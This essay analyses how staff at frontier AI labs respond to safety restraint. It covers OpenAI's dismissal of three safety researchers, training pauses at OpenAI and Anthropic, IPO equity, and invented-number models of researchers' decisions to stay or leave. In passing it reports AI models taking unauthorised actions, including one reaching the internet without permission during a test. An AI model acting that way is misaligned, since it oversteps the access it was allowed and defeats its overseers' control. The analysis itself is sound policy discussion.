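On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter the three published a week later, credits Wang with coining the term "pacing".

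OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but would not describe it. In a statement, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also told NPR that each researcher had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

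Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the break-in. He said a manager told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but that the manager gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property and had removed sensitive details from documents before sending them.

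OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had opened an executive's email. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues say that the executive had given her access for recruiting and that IT had failed to remove it when she asked. They add that she clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information.

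According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs, and that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A company in that position has good reason to worry about secrets, but many people use disappearing messages as a routine precaution, and OpenAI had itself invited Redwood, along with METR, to examine records of the break-in.

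Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the messages may no longer exist. The researchers have an interest in presenting themselves as whistleblowers, and OpenAI has an interest in denying that they are. Even if OpenAI was right about all three, its silence left other employees unsure which conversations might get them fired. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak.

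To reassure staff, an OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The leader added that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations to keep embedding outside auditors, keep models easy to monitor, and protect open discussion with the wider safety field. In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information.

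### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson published his criticism of OpenAI in The Atlantic on 3 October, two days after news of the dismissals. His resignation was probably not a response to them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch's report did not connect the two, and such an essay usually takes longer than two days to write and publish.

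Robinson objected mainly to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted frontier labs to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

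The policy changes that staff had won would not have resolved this objection. A company can support an audit bill and cancel a political donation without changing how it releases products. Robinson was asking OpenAI to work differently, which would require it to give up much more.

He also wrote that his three and a half years made him one of the longest-serving people at the company. OpenAI had grown so fast that most of its staff were new, and new employees may have less standing to challenge a manager and know less about what the company once promised. When someone like Robinson leaves, the colleagues who might have carried on his argument lose the support of someone who has that standing and remembers those promises.

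### Does voice keep people at less cautious labs?

When staff persuade their own lab to be more cautious, fewer of them should leave for a cautious lab. Suppose a researcher at OpenAI would earn $300,000 a year less at Anthropic, and would give up $200,000 a year for each extra unit of caution (the numbers are invented). If Anthropic is two units more cautious, the difference is worth $400,000 a year to her and she moves. If she and her colleagues persuade OpenAI to become one unit more cautious, the difference falls to $200,000 and she stays, so Anthropic loses a recruit even though the industry becomes more careful.

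A safety-minded researcher may also stay at OpenAI, or go there, because like-minded colleagues are rarer there than at Anthropic and she expects to have more influence. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems might deceive people.

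No published job-move figures are recent enough to show whether the campaign slowed the movement of staff from OpenAI to Anthropic, or whether the dismissals sped it up. The campaign depends partly on that movement, because OpenAI's managers have more to fear from unhappy researchers when a rival is ready to hire them. If OpenAI copied enough of Anthropic's practices, its staff would have less reason to leave and would lose some of their power to push for further changes.

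The dismissals may affect recruitment even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. A less cautious lab can attract safety researchers by offering them influence, as OpenAI may have done with Scandinaro. After October 2026, a candidate considering such an offer would want to know whom they could talk to outside the company and what would happen if they disagreed with a launch.

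## The training delays of 2026 and what a longer pause would change

OpenAI had already stopped training its most powerful models because of a safety incident when it dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October 2026. In November, Anthropic postponed its next big training run. These delays are the closest any frontier lab has come to a pause, so they are the nearest thing to a direct test of what staff do when their employer stops training.

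### OpenAI's two stops

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold on 18 August, although smaller runs continued. On 20 September, another of its models got onto the internet without permission during a test, and OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company said it would not resume until it had closed the gap and checked for others by attacking the repaired system. OpenAI was resuming training by 23 October, when it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so the second pause lasted about a month.

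In mid-August, while the largest training runs were still on hold, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers waiting for a very large run to start could still test ideas on smaller models every day.

Some people in the industry credited the Pacing the Frontier statement for the summer's training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) quotes "Roon", a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who wondered whether the statement had succeeded and asked the labs to slow down next time before they lost control of anything. This is only one friendly reaction, and Roon may not speak for many colleagues.

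### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

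This makes the November delay a better test of restraint than OpenAI's stops or Anthropic's own stop in the summer. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer because its models had taken unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Even a researcher who dislikes restraint will usually accept that a company has to repair such a fault, but in November Anthropic chose to wait without one to repair.

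Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had made the same move in the preceding months, with no return date. Anthropic was holding back the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and it limited internal use of one new model. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of at least 60 days.

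The transfers probably matter more to capability researchers than the delay does. Starting a training run in January instead of November sets an engineer back very little, but moving from pretraining to security means doing a different job. The product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security earlier in 2026 knew they could return once their team had met certain security standards. The hundred or so people who moved in November are about 2% of the company's staff, but a larger share of those who train its models. If they resign over the next year at a much higher rate than the teammates who weren't moved, that will be evidence that capability researchers won't accept restraint once it changes their work.

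Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another argued that the delay was only one of several sacrifices, citing the researchers Anthropic was moving to safety work. Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November, which is consistent with a gap that would have happened anyway, but Amodei says that pretraining would otherwise have begun that month. Outsiders can't see the schedule, but the independent evaluators who now work inside the company might be able to check it.

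Some observers took a more cynical view of an earlier Anthropic appeal for a slowdown, connecting the company's talk of safety with its valuation, according to a Fudan University analysis. The appeal came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public. The November announcement fits that theory less well because it came 11 days after trading began, when Anthropic had already raised the money.

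### Why the delays are a weak test

By early December 2026, Anthropic's announcement was only days old. An employee who decided to leave because of it would still have to find another job, negotiate an offer and give notice, and the move would appear in counts based on online profiles months later. New recruits would show up in those counts just as late. Applicants were already paying for interview coaching in August, before the announcement, when the founder of one coaching company estimated that a few thousand dollars could lead to a salary $200,000 higher (quoted in Fortune, 2026). If applications to Anthropic rise this winter, the listing could easily be the cause.

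Both companies also kept most of their research going. Amodei conceded that smaller-scale research would let Anthropic make up some of the lost time, though "far from all" of it. Six weeks is still a serious delay for the company. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, six weeks in late 2026 contain about as much progress as twelve weeks did in late 2025, though an individual researcher has not lost twelve weeks of interesting work.

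Capability researchers annoyed by Anthropic's delay also had no obviously faster employer to join. OpenAI had itself stopped training twice since July. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written in September that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was to defend against other AI, but that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Axios reported that Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

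OpenAI was resuming training in October, before Anthropic's delay began in November, so for a few weeks in each case a restless researcher could have moved to a rival that was still training. But few people would change employers to avoid a wait that would probably end within their first month in the new job.

### Shares and lock-ups

Anthropic's employees became much richer 11 days before they learned of the delay. Anthropic (2026) reported offering 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and other awards covering more than 1.1 billion shares.

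The share price had fallen to $88.30 by the end of the second day. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's announcement, it rose 15.9% to $106.45. Investors did not panic, but ABC News gives no reason for the rise, and one day's trading in a newly listed stock is poor evidence of anything more.

Some 5,300 employees hold about 2.9 billion options and awards, so each extra dollar on the share price adds roughly $550,000 to the average employee's holdings. The rise on 30 November therefore added an average of about $8 million per employee on paper, though most gained much less because a few early employees hold a large part of the total. Nobody at Anthropic had reason that evening to think that *k*, the cost of an act of restraint to each employee, was large. However, a pause that halved the share price would cost the average employee about $29 million.

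But a fall in the share price is a weaker reason to resign than it seems, because employees own their vested shares and would lose just as much on them whether they stayed or moved to a rival. Those shares do give employees a reason to oppose a pause before it happens, as the planned share sale gave OpenAI's staff a reason to want Altman back in 2023.

Unvested shares work differently, because people forfeit them by leaving. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer has $4 million in unvested shares. A rival would have to offer her about $4 million to replace them, but only $2 million if a pause halved the share price. A pause would therefore make Anthropic's staff cheaper to hire away just when they had the most reason to leave. More than half of the engineers in the résumé analysis had been at Anthropic for less than a year, so a large part of newer staff's shares has probably not vested.

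Lock-ups limit when people can sell their shares, but they don't stop anyone from leaving. Under the terms described in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), current and former staff, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Further batches, which include other investors' shares, can be sold as follows.

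| Date | Shares released from lock-up |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion |

The rest follow in stages over the next year. The first four dates fall during the training delay or shortly after it is due to end. If many people leave Anthropic in early 2027, it will be hard to tell whether they disliked the delay or could finally afford to stop working. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, estimated that at least 400 early hires were worth $100 million or more. They would still be very rich if the share price halved, and many joined when the shares were worth little. They may therefore be more willing to accept a pause than people who joined in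 October counting on the listing.

### What a longer pause would cost two researchers

The choice rule gives an idea of what would happen if a delay became a pause. Suppose a cautious lab employs a safety-minded researcher who would give up $500,000 a year for each unit of caution, and a capability researcher who would give up $50,000. A faster rival offers both the same pay, equity and work they have now, and would replace any unvested shares they forfeit. Their lab is normally two units more cautious than the rival, so both prefer to stay.

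If the lab holds back, staying has a cost, which is the equity, the interesting work and any extra money that the researcher could have had at the rival. The researcher stays as long as

*a* × (lab's caution − rival's caution) > cost of staying

so the weight on caution that a person needs in order to stay is the cost divided by the gap in caution. The table applies this to three cases, each counted over one year. All the numbers are invented.

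| Case | Researcher | Equity lost | Work lost | Rival's extra offer | Cost of staying | Gap in caution | Weight needed to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay | Safety-minded | $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $50,000 | 2.5 | $20,000 |
| Six-week delay | Capability | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $100,000 | 2.5 | $40,000 |
| One-year pause, alone | Safety-minded | $1,000,000 | −$200,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | 6 | $167,000 |
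| One-year pause, alone | Capability | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 | $2,400,000 | 6 | $400,000 |
| One-year pause, both labs | Either | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | 2 | $0 |

Both researchers stay through the six-week delay. The capability researcher's decision is close, because she values the extra caution at $125,000 and staying costs her $100,000. She would leave if the rival offered another $30,000.

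If only their lab pauses for a year, the safety-minded researcher stays and the capability researcher leaves. The safety-minded researcher's work improves at first because she can use chips that would have trained the next model, so the table shows the loss to her work as negative. Staying still costs her $1 million overall, but the lab's caution is now worth $3 million to her. The capability researcher loses the experiments she cares about, and the rival lab makes her a high offer because she can start on its next model immediately. Staying would cost her $2.4 million, and she values the caution at only $300,000.

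Her lab could try to keep her. If it made up the lost equity in cash, the weight she needs to stay would fall from $400,000 to about $233,000. If it instead let her keep enough computing power for small experiments, so that she lost only $100,000 of work, the figure would be about $317,000. If the rival made no extra offer, it would be about $267,000. Each of these is still far above her actual weight of $50,000. All three together would lower the figure to about $17,000, and she would stay, but the lab can't control what its rival offers.

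When both labs pause, equity and research suffer equally at each, the rival doesn't urgently need new capability researchers, and the difference in caution returns to its usual two units. Both researchers stay, as would anyone who puts any positive weight on caution. The pause still makes both jobs worse, but switching labs no longer helps.

### A lab that pauses alone

In the example, a lab that pauses alone keeps the safety-minded researcher and loses the people who could train its next model. People who argue against slowing down predict much the same, and earlier evidence gives them some support, since Shazeer and De Freitas left Google when they could not release their chatbot. But some capability researchers value caution highly, as the resignations of Coxon and Zarkesh showed, and a paused lab would probably keep people like them. Whether they could restart training a year later would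 depend on their experience, because a few people who have worked on the largest runs may matter more than hundreds of others.

The lab would probably also find it harder to keep its safety staff. By Amodei's account, the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. If a lab was three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese lab, and it stopped for a year while they continued at the same pace, it would end up nine months behind the American lab and three months behind the Chinese one. Safety researchers who wanted to study the most capable models would then have to work elsewhere.

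If the pause goes into a second year, the safety-minded researcher in the example might lose $1.5 million in equity and $1.5 million in the value of her work, and the rival might offer her another $300,000. She would then need a weight of $550,000 to stay, and hers is $500,000, so she would leave. Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic, which could give them frontier models to study, and researchers like them could leave Anthropic for the same reason.

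The timing would depend on how much researchers could still learn from the old models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and thinks that an extra year or two of alignment research before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, safety researchers could do valuable work at a paused lab for a long time. But he was arguing for coordination, and a lab that paused alone would be studying the risks of models that its rivals had already replaced.

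During a longer pause, money would be less of a problem for Anthropic than chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's pre-listing filing with regulators, puts its funds at $131 billion before the public share sale. The sale raised another $81 billion, according to ABC News. Paying each of 5,300 employees an extra $1 million a year would cost $5.3 billion a year, which Anthropic could easily afford. Compensating them for a halving of the share price would cost about $154 billion, most of its cash. Anthropic had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. It could use those chips to serve customers and do safety research during a pause, but it would need customers to keep paying for models that were falling behind.

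As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic tells investors that it will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, beyond letting in outside evaluators, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A month later the company delayed a model on its own, so the statement did not rule out every delay. But a year's pause would conflict far more with what its new shareholders had read than the six-week delay did.

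Staff might also be able to block a pause. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can generally elect most of the board and is run by people with no financial stake in the company. The founders hold just over half of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a special class of shares lets employees vote on a few questions. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If so, directors who wanted to pause training would need the support of either the founders or the employees. OpenAI's staff had no such vote in 2023 and got their way by threatening to leave.

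### A pause by every lab, and the labs outside it

Coordination looks far better in the example because it leaves no employer moving faster than the others. Amodei argues in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. He means a slower pace, not a halt, and he adds that some forms of it are legally difficult and would need government support. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the summer's decisions to slow down were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify.

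Some researchers would leave the industry even if every lab paused training. A capability researcher with $10 million in shares and no large model to train might join a trading firm, start a robotics company or retire. The labs would be without her skills when they resumed, but she would not be working for a competitor, and competitors would lose people in the same way. The argument that restraint lets less careful developers take the lead mostly concerns people who keep working on frontier models elsewhere.

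They could do that at a lab outside the agreement. Suppose it offered the capability researcher $500,000 more in equity, work that she valued $600,000 more highly and an extra $500,000 to join. Moving would be worth $1.6 million to her. If her own lab were six units more cautious than the newcomer, she would need to put a weight of about $267,000 on each unit of caution to stay. With a weight of $50,000, she would leave. A newcomer that could get few chips would probably attract less investment, and might have no extra equity or money to offer her. If its only advantage was work worth $100,000 more to her, the weight needed would fall to about $17,000 and she would stay. An agreement that limited access to computing power would therefore help participating labs keep their staff, as well as slow the labs that had not signed.

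Opponents of a slowdown mention Chinese labs more than any other outsiders. If American companies stopped for a year and China did not, a lead of six to 12 months would disappear. Chinese labs are probably less of a threat to American labs' staffing, because most researchers in San Francisco would not move to Beijing or Shenzhen, although some who came from China might. Researchers would be much more likely to join a new company nearby. Safe Superintelligence, Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop show how quickly well-known researchers can start a lab of their own. An agreement that named only today's frontier companies would not cover a new one. Amodei's proposed legislation would avoid this problem, at least within the United States, by blocking any model that reaches certain capabilities without matching safeguards, whoever trains it.

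A lab could also sign the agreement and then train a large model in secret, but it would struggle to use that model in recruiting. To attract capability researchers from other labs, it would have to tell them it offered frontier work they could not get elsewhere, and anyone it told could report it. One LessWrong reader expected the same kind of exposure if Anthropic's own delay were false. Secret training therefore threatens the agreement itself more than other labs' ability to keep their staff.

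### AI agents in place of employees

Losing researchers may matter less if AI is doing much of the research. By Anthropic's count in October 2026, its AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. METR's researchers also thought help from AI explained much of the company's faster progress.

How much this protects a lab depends on what the agents need from people. Suppose an hour of an agent's work is worth half an hour of an employee's (an invented figure). For each hour an employee works, the lab then gets the equivalent of four hours, one from the employee and three from the agents. If a tenth of the staff leave and the agents carry on without them, the lab loses 2.5% of its work. If the agents those people directed can do nothing useful without them, it loses 10%.

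Fortune reports that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handled much of that work. OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up or pause. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it suggests that a lab can replace an engineer who fixes software more easily than a person who decides which experiments get thousands of chips.

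Agents could even make losing such people more damaging to a lab. A researcher who moves to a rival can direct its agents as well as she directed her old lab's. If each researcher's judgement guides six hours of other work for every hour of her own, and nobody left behind can guide that work equally well, her departure takes more from one lab and gives more to the other than it would have a few years ago.

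A paused lab would face another difficulty if it used agents to replace lost staff. The signers of the Pacing the Frontier statement were worried above all about AI that automates AI research, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant as a small first limit on it. If a lab lost its capability researchers during a pause and used agents to prepare the next model, it would be doing the automated AI research it had paused to avoid. It could instead use the agents, and the chips freed by the pause, for alignment and security. The agents would then add to the work of the safety-minded researchers who had stayed, but they would not replace the people the lab needed to train another frontier model.
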